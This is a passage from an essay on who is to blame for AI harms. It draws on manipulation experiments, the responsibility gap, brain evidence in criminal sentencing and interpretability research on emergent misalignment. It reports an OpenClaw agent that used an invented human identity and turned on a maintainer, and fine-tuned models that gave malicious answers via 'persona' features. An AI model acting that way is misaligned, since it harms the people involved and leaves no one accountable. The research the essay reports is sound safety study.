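| Planned, but workers attacked another village | 6.01 | 4.27 |

Greene and Cohen said that the designers' intentions are irrelevant to Mr. Puppet's responsibility, but participants blamed the workers about a point less when somebody had secretly wanted the attack. When the workers went to the wrong village, their blame rose slightly while the government's stayed the same, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame. In further experiments with four different stories, Phillips and Shaw found that participants blamed the workers and their counterparts less because they saw the manipulator as having made them do it.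 How wrongly the manipulator had acted did not explain the drop.

The accidental version matters most for AI. In it, the government did not want anyone to die, but participants still blamed it nearly as much as they blamed the killers. They were not told how the government accidentally set fire to its own food stores, so they may well have assumed that it was careless.

Diana, the neuroscientists and Mr. Puppet's scientist all pick the deed first and then build or adjust a person to do it. An AI developer usually sets out to make a model useful and gets a few dangerous answers it never wanted along with the useful ones. But someone who fine-tuned a health chatbot to recommend fatal doses would be in the same position as Mr. Puppet's scientist. A company that trained a chatbot to keep people talking, knowing that it would sometimes encourage a user in trouble, wouldn't intend the harm but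 would knowingly risk it. As far as anyone can tell from the trace, the developer in the dosage case neither intended the harm nor knowingly risked it, so the case against it has to rest on what it knew, what it could control and how careful it was.

### Whether the model can be to blame

Othello and the industrial workers are people, so they can share the blame with whoever set them up, but a chatbot probably cannot. Buddeberg (2026) reports in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers currently think AI systems cannot bear responsibility, because they lack freedom, the ability to act for reasons, and higher-level intentionality (roughly, beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires). The claim that they cannot act for reasons may be the weakest. Pereboom counts Plum's reasoning as responsive to reasons because it would have led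 to a different decision if his reasons had been different. A chatbot that recommended a lower dose when told that the patient had kidney disease would pass a crude version of that test.

A chatbot is not a sensible target for blame. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI system, punish it or make it feel remorse. Its developer would also be poorly placed to blame it. De Marco and Cyr describe an argument by Patrick Todd in which God creates a world knowing that a man named Ernie will commit a murder in it. Even people who think Ernie is guilty may feel that God is in no position to blame him. Air Canada was in a similar position when it blamed its chatbot, though Ernie, unlike the chatbot, might have deserved the blame.

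In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide and assign as is useful, and set aside whether an AI system really is a person. Maritime law already does this with ships. Because an owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

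Legal personhood is a reasonable way to get compensation from an AI system that has money and no owner. But the pharmacy's chatbot has a developer and a pharmacy chain behind it, both easy to find, and making it a legal person would mostly give them someone else to blame. The proposal also wouldn't show that an AI system deserves blame, and Leibo and colleagues don't think there is any such fact to discover.

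If the model can't be blameworthy, it has no share of the blame to pass to the developer. Similarly, when a bridge collapses, the engineer is to blame if she was careless with the loads, and if nobody was careless, there may be nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI will leave us with nobody to blame much more often than bridges do. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, writing about machines that learn from experience, so that their makers can no longer predict or control what they do. As Kiener presents the argument in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a person is morally responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what was going to happen. The AI systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand. When such a system hurts someone, the argument goes, nobody meets both conditions,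 so nobody is responsible.

The argument's weakness is that it covers only the moment of the harm. De Marco and Cyr distinguish direct responsibility from derivative responsibility, which a person has for one thing because he is responsible for an earlier one. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car and no idea where it is going, but people blame him because he set out exhausted. A developer that can't predict what its model will tell patients can at least know that it can't, and it still decides whether to offer the model to a pharmacy. This doesn't close every gap in responsibility, since a company might test a model thoroughly and release it with good reason, and the model might still cause harm.

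Kiener thinks that somebody is responsible even then, in a sense weaker than blame. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee it.

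Kiener then supposes that AI is driving the vehicle. Engineers wrote its software, testers simulated unusual situations, compliance officers checked it against the rules, designers decided how many alerts the user would see, and the user chose how attentive to be. All of them must answer for the death if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener therefore disagrees with those who see a responsibility gap in such cases and argues that responsibility is abundant.

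Kiener calls his case for this an inference to the best explanation and admits that it isn't conclusive. Someone who worries about a gap in blame could also accept all of it and still worry, since a driver who did nothing wrong is not blameworthy, however much he owes the parents. But on Kiener's account, answering for something means giving your reasons for what you did, so developers can't excuse themselves by listing causes. A developer that gave the woman with arthritis a diagram of the daily-dosing feature would have explained how the chatbot went wrong, but not why the company thought it was ready for patients.

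Naming many responsible parties achieves little if none of them is ever held to account. Nguyen and colleagues warn that accountability can be spread across so many people that nobody bears it, or directed at a machine that can't bear it. They wrote 20 questions for spotting such situations and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, including an incident in which an OpenClaw agent turned on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They found 17 of the 20 warning signs. The agent used an invented human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the agent was the only party anyone could name. The researchers conclude that some arrangements can't produce accountability, however hard people try, unless the arrangements themselves change. That may well be true, but the difficulty here is identifying people. Whoever set the agent running may deserve blame even if nobody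 ever learns who they are.

### Knowing afterward

Tracing a model's internals supplies some of the knowledge that the argument says nobody has, but too late to close the gap. In the dosage case, researchers found the daily-dosing feature after the woman had been hospitalized. Their finding is good evidence that the feature was in the model when it answered her, but it is no evidence that anyone at the company knew about it then.

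Mr. Puppet's scientist had both kinds of knowledge. He planned the murder and had every reason to expect it, but the early letters surprised him, and he worked out the explanation about the eighth chromosome only in retrospect. If that explanation is right, he is causally responsible for the letters too, though he did not foresee them. A trace makes such a lack of foresight easy to overlook, because a wrong answer looks inevitable once its mechanism has a name and a diagram.

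A later trace can still be evidence of what the developer could have found. If the researchers needed only an afternoon and a tool the developer already had, then the developer could have known about the feature even if nobody did, and it is fair to ask whether a careful company would have looked. If the researchers had to spend a year inventing a new method, the trace helps the developer, at least on the question of whether it could have found the feature.

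Responsibility has to depend on what people should have found out as well as what they knew, or a company could protect itself by never investigating. Buddeberg discusses the political theorist Iris Marion Young's complaint that a system based on individual liability excuses people who plead that they didn't know enough. In law, that plea is subject to the test of foreseeability, and morally, ignorance excuses people only if they made a reasonable effort to avoid it.

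In most cases, a developer could have discovered the harmful behavior, and known to prevent it, without examining the model's internals. Here, the developer could have asked its chatbot a few hundred questions about drugs taken weekly and read the answers. If it saw errors and released the chatbot anyway, the trace adds little to the case against it. If every answer was right, a trace that tied the error to some rare phrasing would count in the developer's favor.

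The trace has a similar effect on the premise about control. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the chatbot gave the right dose, so changing the model would have prevented this error. But being able to do something usually requires knowing how. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can't open it, even though they are physically able to dial the right numbers. Similarly, before the trace, the developer had the means to change the feature but didn't know what to change. It did control other things, such as whether to release the model and whether to let it answer questions about doses or have it refer patients to a pharmacist. The gap argument overlooks this kind of control, which the developer had whether or not anyone ever examined the model's internals.

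After the trace, the developer knows about the feature and has a way to suppress it. If it leaves the chatbot as it is and a second patient takes a weekly drug every day, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know or that there was nothing it could do.

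## What brain evidence does to sentences

Neurologists in Virginia once found a physical cause of a man's sexual offending, and surgeons removed it. The man, a 40-year-old schoolteacher, had no history of sexual interest in children. In 2000 he began collecting pornography, some of it showing children and adolescents, and then made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. According to The Hook's *Pedophile fix*, he failed a treatment program and went to an emergency room the day before his sentencing.

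He went to the hospital with a headache and trouble with his balance. He asked nurses for sex, seemed not to care that he had urinated on himself, and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. A scan showed a tumor the size of an egg displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes that helps people restrain their impulses. Two of the neurologists who treated him, Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, published the case in 2003, and *From Neuroscience to Law* (2020), a philosophical article on brain evidence, retells it. After surgeons removed the tumor, the man regained control of himself, completed a Sexaholics Anonymous program and went home, apparently no longer a threat to his stepdaughter. A year later the headache came back and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumor had regrown, and his symptoms subsided again after surgeons removed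 it.

### A cause that came and went

Lawyers can seldom show this much about a brain. They usually have only a scan taken after the crime that shows an abnormality, and many people with similar scans have never hurt anyone. The schoolteacher's behavior appeared as the tumor grew, stopped after surgery, returned with the tumor, and stopped again after a second operation. The treatment program or the shock of the conviction could explain why he improved the first time, but not why he relapsed, since he had already completed the program and still had the conviction. He is only one patient, and his operations weren't an experiment, but the evidence resembles what researchers get when they suppress a feature in a model and the answer changes.

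It is harder to say what the tumor did to him. It may have given him a new desire for children, or it may have weakened his control over all his sexual impulses, including some he had always managed to ignore. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which sexual behavior toward children followed brain damage, and thinks they look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a change in whom the patient is attracted to. The schoolteacher's behavior toward the adult nurses fits that view. CBS News quoted a neurosurgeon, Patrick Kelly, as saying he had never seen a tumor turn someone into a pedophile. Under either explanation the behavior should stop after surgery, so the two operations don't help decide which explanation is right.

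The schoolteacher seems to have known that his behavior was wrong, since he hid the pornography and was afraid of what he might do to his landlady. Knowing that an act is wrong and being able to hold back from it are separate abilities, and the tumor seems to have damaged mainly the second. American states disagree about whether that is enough for an insanity defense. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, sets out the rules in a study of insanity cases (Denno (2026), *An Empirical Study of Malingering in Insanity Cases Across Twelve Decades*). Nearly half of the jurisdictions that have the defense use some version of the M'Naghten rule, an English test from 1843. It excuses a defendant if mental disease kept him from understanding what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. The schoolteacher's defense would probably fail under that rule. Thirteen states and the District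 of Columbia use a test from the Model Penal Code, which also excuses a defendant who lacked "substantial capacity" to obey the law. He would have had a real chance under that test. Congress and some states dropped the part about capacity to obey the law after a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had tried to kill President Reagan. The same two scans could therefore support an acquittal in some states and be of little use in others.

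The scans carry weight because there was other evidence that he had lost control. He asked nurses for sex the day before a judge was due to sentence him for a sexual offense, and the scans explained why he was not managing his impulses. *From Neuroscience to Law* argues that brain findings can bear on responsibility by identifying the neural basis of a failure for which there is independent evidence. Without such evidence, Morse's objection applies, since every crime has causes in the brain.

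### Brain evidence in court records

Few offenders have a tumor that a surgeon can remove. *How Prosecutors and Defense Attorneys Differ in Their Use of Neuroscience Evidence* (Denno, 2016) examines more typical cases. Denno searched Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main databases of American legal decisions, for every criminal case from 1992 to 2012 that addressed neuroscience evidence, and found 800. She counted brain images, such as MRI and CT scans, and other tests of brain function, including intelligence tests. Of the 800 cases, 514 concerned only the defendant's brain, 39 concerned both the defendant's and the victim's, and 247 concerned only the victim's, usually because the prosecution wanted to prove how severe an injury was. Most of the defendants were convicted murderers, and most were eligible for the death penalty.

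In *The Myth of the Double-Edged Sword*, Denno (2015) found that defense lawyers usually offered brain evidence to reduce a punishment, especially in the penalty phase of death penalty trials, and that the defendant's future danger was rarely an issue. She rejected the view, common among legal scholars, that such evidence is a double-edged sword. On that view, a defendant with something wrong with his brain may seem less to blame, but if the problem persists, he may also seem more likely to offend again, and a judge or jury could respond by keeping him locked up for longer or sentencing him to death.

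Denno also found that courts expect defense lawyers to look for brain evidence. A convicted defendant in the United States can ask for relief on the ground that his lawyer's work was deficient and that this changed the outcome. Nearly all the successful claims in her collection concerned lawyers who had failed to investigate, gather or understand neuroscience evidence. Evidently judges think such evidence can change a sentence. The claims don't show how often it does, because the usual relief was a new hearing or a new trial, where a jury could impose the same sentence.

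Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, did the other large American count, covering cases from 2005 to 2012. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviews her work and an international comparison, which found that the use of such evidence rose at similar rates in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, and England and Wales, and leveled off around 2010. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* (2022) reports that about 100 American judicial opinions discussed neuroscientific evidence in 2005, and as many as 300 did in 2012. It also cites an estimate that only 20 percent of defendants who used the evidence got a favorable outcome.

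According to *Forensic Value of Genetic Variants Associated with Anti-Social Behavior*, defendants offer neurobiological evidence in about 5 or 6 percent of murder trials and 25 percent of death penalty trials, but only about 15 percent of the opinions that discuss such evidence involve a radiological examination of the defendant's brain. The trial figures are rough. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* that it isn't feasible to estimate how often lower courts hear brain evidence, and that the figure for murder trials is based on cases documented on appeal.

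The reliance on appeals also affects the success rate. Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea or a jury's verdict, and neither usually produces a written opinion that a database could include. Suppose that 100 defendants offer brain evidence at trial and 50 of them get a lighter sentence because of it. Those 50 have little reason to appeal. The other 50 do appeal, and 10 of them win. A researcher who saw only the appeals would report a success rate of 20 percent, although the evidence had helped 60 of the 100 defendants. The real rate might instead be lower than the opinions suggest, since judges may be more likely to write about brain evidence when it made a difference. Even a complete set of records could not show how much of a favorable outcome was due to the scan, because no defendant is tried both with and without it.

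Denno has since extended her collection back to 1900 and forward to 2020, which brings it to 8,335 cases. It now includes cases in which an expert testified about a defendant's brain or mind without any test. Insanity was at issue in 3,108 cases, but the share of cases involving insanity fell from 94 percent in the first decade to 10 percent in the last. She attributes the fall partly to outrage over Hinckley's acquittal and partly to lawyers finding other uses for brain evidence, such as arguing against a death sentence. The way she selected cases may also explain some of the fall. There were no brain scans in 1905, so an expert's opinion about a defendant's sanity was one of the few ways for a case to qualify.

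In 302 of the insanity cases, somebody claimed that the defendant was malingering, or faking an illness. Such claims came up in 3 percent of insanity cases in the early 1900s and 19 percent in the 2010s. Denno found that they hurt the defendant nearly two-thirds of the time, and that the defense's evidence persuaded the court otherwise in only four cases. Experts mostly relied on interviews and on how the defendant behaved. They used brain imaging to investigate malingering in 3.3 percent of the cases and neuropsychological tests in 27.2 percent. If this is typical, a defendant who offers brain evidence has more reason to expect the prosecutor to accuse him of faking than to argue that his brain makes him dangerous.

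### The same crime with and without a brain explanation

Nobody can rerun a trial without the brain scan, but an experimenter can describe the same crime to two groups of people and give only one group a biological explanation. *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2012 experiment in which Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery did this with 181 American trial judges. All the judges read about a man convicted of aggravated battery and a psychiatrist's testimony that he was a psychopath, roughly a person without empathy or remorse. Some also read that his psychopathy was related to a variant of the MAOA gene, which affects how the body breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers in the brain. Those judges sentenced him to an average of 12.8 years in prison, and the others to 13.9.

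The genetic explanation reduced sentences by about 8 percent, but only compared with those from judges who had read that the man was a psychopath without reading the explanation. Judges treated psychopathy as a reason for a longer sentence, and every group was told about it. The genetic explanation may therefore have only partly offset the effect of the diagnosis, and the man might have received the shortest sentence if his lawyer had mentioned neither. Legal critics also objected that the experimenters had told the judges that no treatment had worked on adult psychopaths, which could have prompted them to think about future danger.

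Fuss and colleagues repeated the experiment with 372 German judges and got a different result. Judges who read about the gene considered the man less legally responsible but did not shorten his prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the genetic evidence, 23 percent of the judges ordered his involuntary commitment to a forensic psychiatric hospital, compared with 6 percent without it. The evidence therefore seems to have counted both for and against him. However, Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that only about 2 percent of German judges took part, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject.

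Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then ran their own version with 317 German law students. The students read about a young man, diagnosed as a psychopath by an expert, who had killed his former girlfriend. One group read that a brain injury explained the psychopathy, another that the MAOA gene did, and a third got no biological explanation. On a scale from 1 (not legally responsible) to 3 (fully responsible), the average rating was 2.05 with the brain injury and 2.29 with no explanation. The gene made no significant difference to this rating, and neither explanation significantly changed the type of custody or the length of the prison sentence. Average sentences were slightly longer with the brain injury (10.1 years) and the gene (10.5) than with no biological explanation (9.2), but these averages come from only 121 students and the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers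 also did not assign students to the groups at random. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a brain injury reduces perceived legal responsibility, but weak evidence about sentences.

### Blame, treatment and danger

In most of these experiments, participants had to express their whole judgment of the offender in one prison sentence. Someone who thinks a man deserves less punishment but is more dangerous might choose the same number of years as someone who thinks neither. Cheung and Heine found opposing effects of this kind with a genetic explanation of violence. Some participants thought the offender had less conscious control and preferred shorter sentences. Others thought he was more likely to reoffend and preferred longer ones. In two of their three studies, the average sentence did not change.

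Allen and colleagues separated the two motives by asking for two numbers. They recruited 330 Americans online and described a man who had sexually assaulted a neighbor. Participants chose a prison term of up to four years, and then up to four further years of involuntary treatment in a hospital. Some read that neurologists had found a large tumor in the part of his brain that controls impulses, which surgeons had either removed or found inoperable. Others read that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and that therapy had either succeeded or failed. A final group read that he was healthy, and recommended 2.49 years in prison and 0.46 in a hospital. The others averaged as follows, with blame and danger on a scale from 1 to 7:

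| What participants read | Years in prison | Years in hospital | Blame | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, removed | 0.69 | 1.39 | 5.23 | 4.33 |
| Tumor, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 5.44 | 6.21 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy worked | 1.39 | 1.27 | 5.98 | 5.09 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 6.06 | 6.13 |

The man whose tumor was removed closely resembles the Virginia schoolteacher, and participants gave him less than a third of the healthy man's prison term. They gave the man with the inoperable tumor less than half. But if you add the hospital term, the man with the inoperable tumor spends 3.8 years in custody and the healthy man just under 3, even though most people would consider the healthy man more blameworthy.

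A tumor reduced prison terms by 0.7 years compared with a psychological disorder, whether or not doctors could treat it. It also lengthened hospital terms by about a third of a year on average, but this result is less certain. If tumors made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 22. Participants rated the man no more dangerous with an inoperable tumor than after failed therapy, and less dangerous after successful surgery than after successful therapy. These ratings contradict Allen and colleagues' prediction that the tumor would lengthen hospital terms by making him seem dangerous. The researchers suggest that people may have felt obliged to care for a man with a diseased brain, or may have wanted to keep him at a distance, but they did not test either idea.

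Danger ratings depended mostly on whether the treatment had worked. The man with the inoperable tumor scored nearly two points higher for danger than the man whose surgeons had removed it, but their blame scores were almost the same. This is sensible, because surgery after the assault can affect what a man does next but not how much control he had at the time.

An experiment at London's National Theatre also suggests that people worry less about a brain that can change. In the play *Brainstorm*, teenagers explained that the parts of the brain that make risks rewarding mature before the parts that restrain impulses. In *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes*, Blakey (2017) surveyed 728 people, some before the performance and some after. They read about either a young man or an older man who had committed three serious assaults in three years. People who had seen the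 play held the young man less responsible, especially for his first assault, and thought him less likely than the older man to offend again. They did not hold the older man less responsible. They had heard in the play that the teenage brain was beyond the teenager's control and that he would grow out of it, so a biological explanation could reduce both blame and fear.

### Experiments in which brain evidence changed nothing

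Several experiments found no effect on sentences. In *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?*, Blakey and Kremsmayer (2018) asked 759 people, most of them British, Austrian or American, to sentence a man who had attacked his neighbor with a hammer after the neighbor's lawnmower threw a stone through his window and he found the neighbor's flirtatious messages on his girlfriend's phone. The defense attributed the man's usual degree of self-control either to him or to his brain. Participants who read about his brain held him less responsible for having an impulsive character, but they blamed and punished him just as much for the attack and considered him just as dangerous. They were also more inclined to think that he had really wanted to do it.

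This is a problem for Greene and Cohen's prediction that people who see the physical causes of an act will feel less urge to blame. The participants accepted that the man's brain had made him impulsive and still blamed him for what he did on impulse, which is roughly what Morse says they should do. But Blakey and Kremsmayer described an ordinary man with a temper, whereas Allen and colleagues described a large tumor. A tumor gives people a reason to doubt that a man could have controlled himself, unlike a statement that his self-control depends on his brain.

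Other results are just as mixed. Allen and colleagues cite two studies in which neurobiological evidence of psychopathic or antisocial tendencies had no effect on prison terms, and four experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues that together showed no effect on guilty verdicts. Death sentences may be easier to change. In a mock trial by Greene and Cahill (a different Greene), brain evidence made jurors less likely to choose death, but only when an expert had described the defendant as a high risk to others. If brain evidence mainly frightened people, it should have harmed those defendants most.

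Greene and Cohen's forecast was about the public's beliefs in general, and the evidence for it has weakened. Shariff and colleagues had people read a passage arguing that the brain leaves no room for free will, and then sentence a man who had beaten someone to death. On average, those readers chose a sentence half as long as people who had not read the passage. But Blakey reports that a later series of similar studies failed to reproduce this. Participants came to doubt free will in general, but they still thought the particular offender had acted freely, and blamed him as much as before.

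The influence of brain evidence also seems to depend on what people think prison is for, according to *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*. That may explain some of the disagreement between experiments, because participants in most of them weren't told what a sentence was supposed to achieve.

### Where the records and the experiments clash

Denno calls the double-edged sword a myth, but the German judges were nearly four times as likely to commit a man to a hospital when they read about his genes. Part of the conflict comes from who presented the evidence. The German increase appeared when the prosecution presented it, and an earlier survey by Denno found no American case in which prosecutors had introduced behavioral genetics. Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues think prosecutors presenting such evidence is especially unrealistic in Germany, and left that scenario out of their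 own experiment. Denno also compared her American results with studies from Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, and England and Wales, though not Germany, and concluded that the double-edged sword "does not fully reflect reality," as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence in Brain Injury Cases* reports.

"Myth" still seems too strong. Denno herself examined 39 death penalty cases, mostly appeals over a lawyer's poor work, in which the defense used brain evidence to argue that the defendant had not formed the required intent. A substantial number of the courts weighed the evidence as a double-edged sword, assuming that prosecutors could have turned it against the defendant and speculating about how a jury would have taken it. Prosecutors may seldom argue that a damaged brain makes a defendant dangerous, but some judges raise that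 argument themselves when they decide whether the defense lawyer's failure mattered. Denno criticizes the courts for this, and the experiments give her some support, because brain evidence rarely led participants to choose longer prison terms.

The available sentences differ too. Most of Denno's defendants faced death or a long prison term, and an American jury in a death penalty case typically chooses between execution and life imprisonment. Allen and colleagues' participants could send a man to a hospital, as German judges can. Worry about what an offender might do, or a wish to have him treated, is more likely to lead to extra confinement when the court can order confinement for that purpose. A count of American murder cases would mostly miss this effect.

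The experiments also leave out what seems to be the most important dispute in real insanity cases, whether the defendant is ill at all. Blakey and Kremsmayer told participants to assume that everything they read was true, and Allen and colleagues' participants had no prosecution expert to contradict the neurologists. In court, a prosecutor can argue that the defendant is faking, which seems to work often, judging by Denno's figures. The experiments may therefore overstate how much brain evidence would help a real defendant. The estimate that 20 percent of defendants benefit may be too low if those who won lighter sentences at trial never appealed.

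The experiments suggest that a brain explanation sometimes reduces blame, particularly when it describes a serious injury or disease. They are better evidence than the records of whether such explanations change people's judgments, but the records are more useful for learning how lawyers use them. Neither source supports a general rule that a scan will shorten or lengthen a sentence.

### Repair without blame

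The people in these experiments were judging a man, and they may judge a company differently. But with AI too, an explanation can reduce blame for a harm and still be a good reason to restrict or repair whatever caused it. If no careful developer could have found the daily-dosing feature before release, the developer is less to blame for the overdose. But the chatbot could still give the next patient the same answer, so even if neither company is at fault, the pharmacy chain should stop it from answering questions about doses until the developer has suppressed the feature and tested the result.

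This reasoning makes it hard to explain to the man with the inoperable tumor why his longer custody is fair. Taking a chatbot offline does not confine anyone, although patients lose a service that some may need and the companies lose money. So there is less reason to wait for a finding of fault before restricting a chatbot than before confining a person.

The schoolteacher's tumor grew back, and his doctors learned of it only because his symptoms returned. A chatbot's error could also return if its developer suppresses a feature and later retrains the model, so the developer would do better to keep testing the chatbot with questions about drugs taken weekly than to wait for another patient to be hurt. Even a successful repair would not make the developer any less to blame for the first overdose.

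## What tracing a model's internals can establish

Causal claims about models are much easier to test than causal claims about brains. A researcher who suspects a feature in a model can suppress it, restore it and ask the model the same question as often as she likes. Doctors could not put the Virginia schoolteacher's tumor back to check that it had caused his behavior. Tracing a tested mechanism back to something the developer did is harder, although researchers have recently managed it in a few cases.

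### How researchers make a trace

Researchers begin by looking for a candidate feature. While a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. These patterns are the features, and researchers work out what each one represents by reading the texts in which it is most active.

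At this point they know only which texts a feature is active in. To find out whether it affects an answer, they have to change it and leave the question alone. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, set out the logic, which would work like this in the dosage case:

1. Ask the model how often to take the drug, and record the probability it gives to the answer "day."
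2. Ask again in exactly the same words, but overwrite the feature's value partway through the computation and let the rest run as usual.
3. Subtract the new probability from the old one.

The result is the feature's indirect effect, m(z) − m(z′), where m is the probability of "day" for a given value of the feature, z is the feature's normal value for this question, and z′ is the value the researchers substitute. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when they set the feature to zero, the indirect effect is 0.7. Damaging a network almost anywhere might change its answer, so they should also do the same to, say, fifty features picked at random. If the probability hardly moves for those, they can be fairly confident that the daily-dosing feature matters.

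Researchers can also replace a feature's value with something other than zero. In activation patching, they copy the value from a run on a different question, such as one about a drug for which the model correctly answers "week." In steering, they add or subtract the feature's pattern in the activations throughout a response and see whether a behavior appears or disappears. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of substitute value significantly affects which parts of the network look influential. Two teams could therefore attribute the same wrong answer to different features.

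In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim that people often confuse. Researchers studying a model that refuses dangerous requests might claim that a feature is active when the model refuses, which is a correlation. They might claim that suppressing the feature makes refusals rarer over some set of prompts, which is the effect of an intervention. Or they might claim that suppressing it would have changed the response to one particular prompt, which is a counterfactual. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before.

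Explaining why the woman with arthritis got the wrong dose requires a counterfactual about her case, which an average over a thousand other questions doesn't supply. Researchers can get closer by rerunning her exact question, but only if somebody has kept the conversation, the pharmacy chain's standing instructions and that version of the model. OpenAI says the version Sam Nelson used is no longer available, so nobody can do this experiment in his case unless the company kept a copy and is willing to run it.

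### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general, has come closest to connecting a mechanism with a developer's choices. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. When asked a set of unrelated questions, it also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. One such answer was that humanity should be subservient to AI.

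Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither made the models malicious, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So flawed code alone wasn't enough, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered too. The size of the effect varies a lot. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that when the experiment was repeated on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the model gave misaligned answers only 2.1 or 4.8 percent of the time, depending on the prompt format.

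Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on either the correct or the incorrect answers. When they asked a copy trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

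To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten controlled the misbehavior most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active in text where a morally dubious character is speaking. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made such answers rarer. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that bad advice is easier to predict if one of the nastier characters is giving it. Fine-tuning on bad advice would therefore strengthen that character, making the other things it might say more likely too.

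Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured this in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, after which it gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the model. They then steered versions with no harmful fine-tuning, using one feature at a time. A single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature raised the rate in Google's Gemma 3 27B to 62 percent. They also tried random features in three of the models, and the average rate was 0.2 percent or less even at the most effective strength. Steering also lowered the rate in a misaligned copy of Gemma 2 9B, from 27.5 percent to 1.25 percent, when they strengthened a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty.

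Only 25 of the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues had picked out as promising could produce misalignment. In two of the models, suppressing the feature that was best at making a well-behaved copy misbehave did not reliably correct the copies that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Adding a feature to a well-behaved model shows that the feature can cause a harm. To show that it caused the harm in a particular model, researchers have to suppress it in that model.

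The full explanation of emergent misalignment has three steps, and the evidence for them differs:

- *Pretraining gives the model its persona features.* This concerns training, and the evidence is correlational. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features and found many villains and stories of domination. But the pages came from a public collection that may not match what the models' developers used, and nobody has trained a model from scratch without such pages to see whether the features still form.
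- *Fine-tuning on flawed answers makes those features more active.* This concerns a training choice, and the evidence is good, because researchers trained otherwise identical models on flawed and sound answers and compared them.
- *The more active features make the model answer maliciously.* This concerns the mechanism, and steering provides the evidence.

If a company fine-tuned a chatbot on flawed answers and it turned malicious, investigators would learn far more about the company from comparing the two training sets than from steering the model. The comparison also wouldn't require any knowledge of the model's features.

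*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also extracts the persona pattern from models before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports the idea that the pattern is a cause of the later misbehavior and not just a description of it.

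Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to undo. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. They caution that other kinds of misbehavior may be harder to correct. Still, a developer that learned of this problem would have little excuse for not fixing it.

### Predicting the effect of training data

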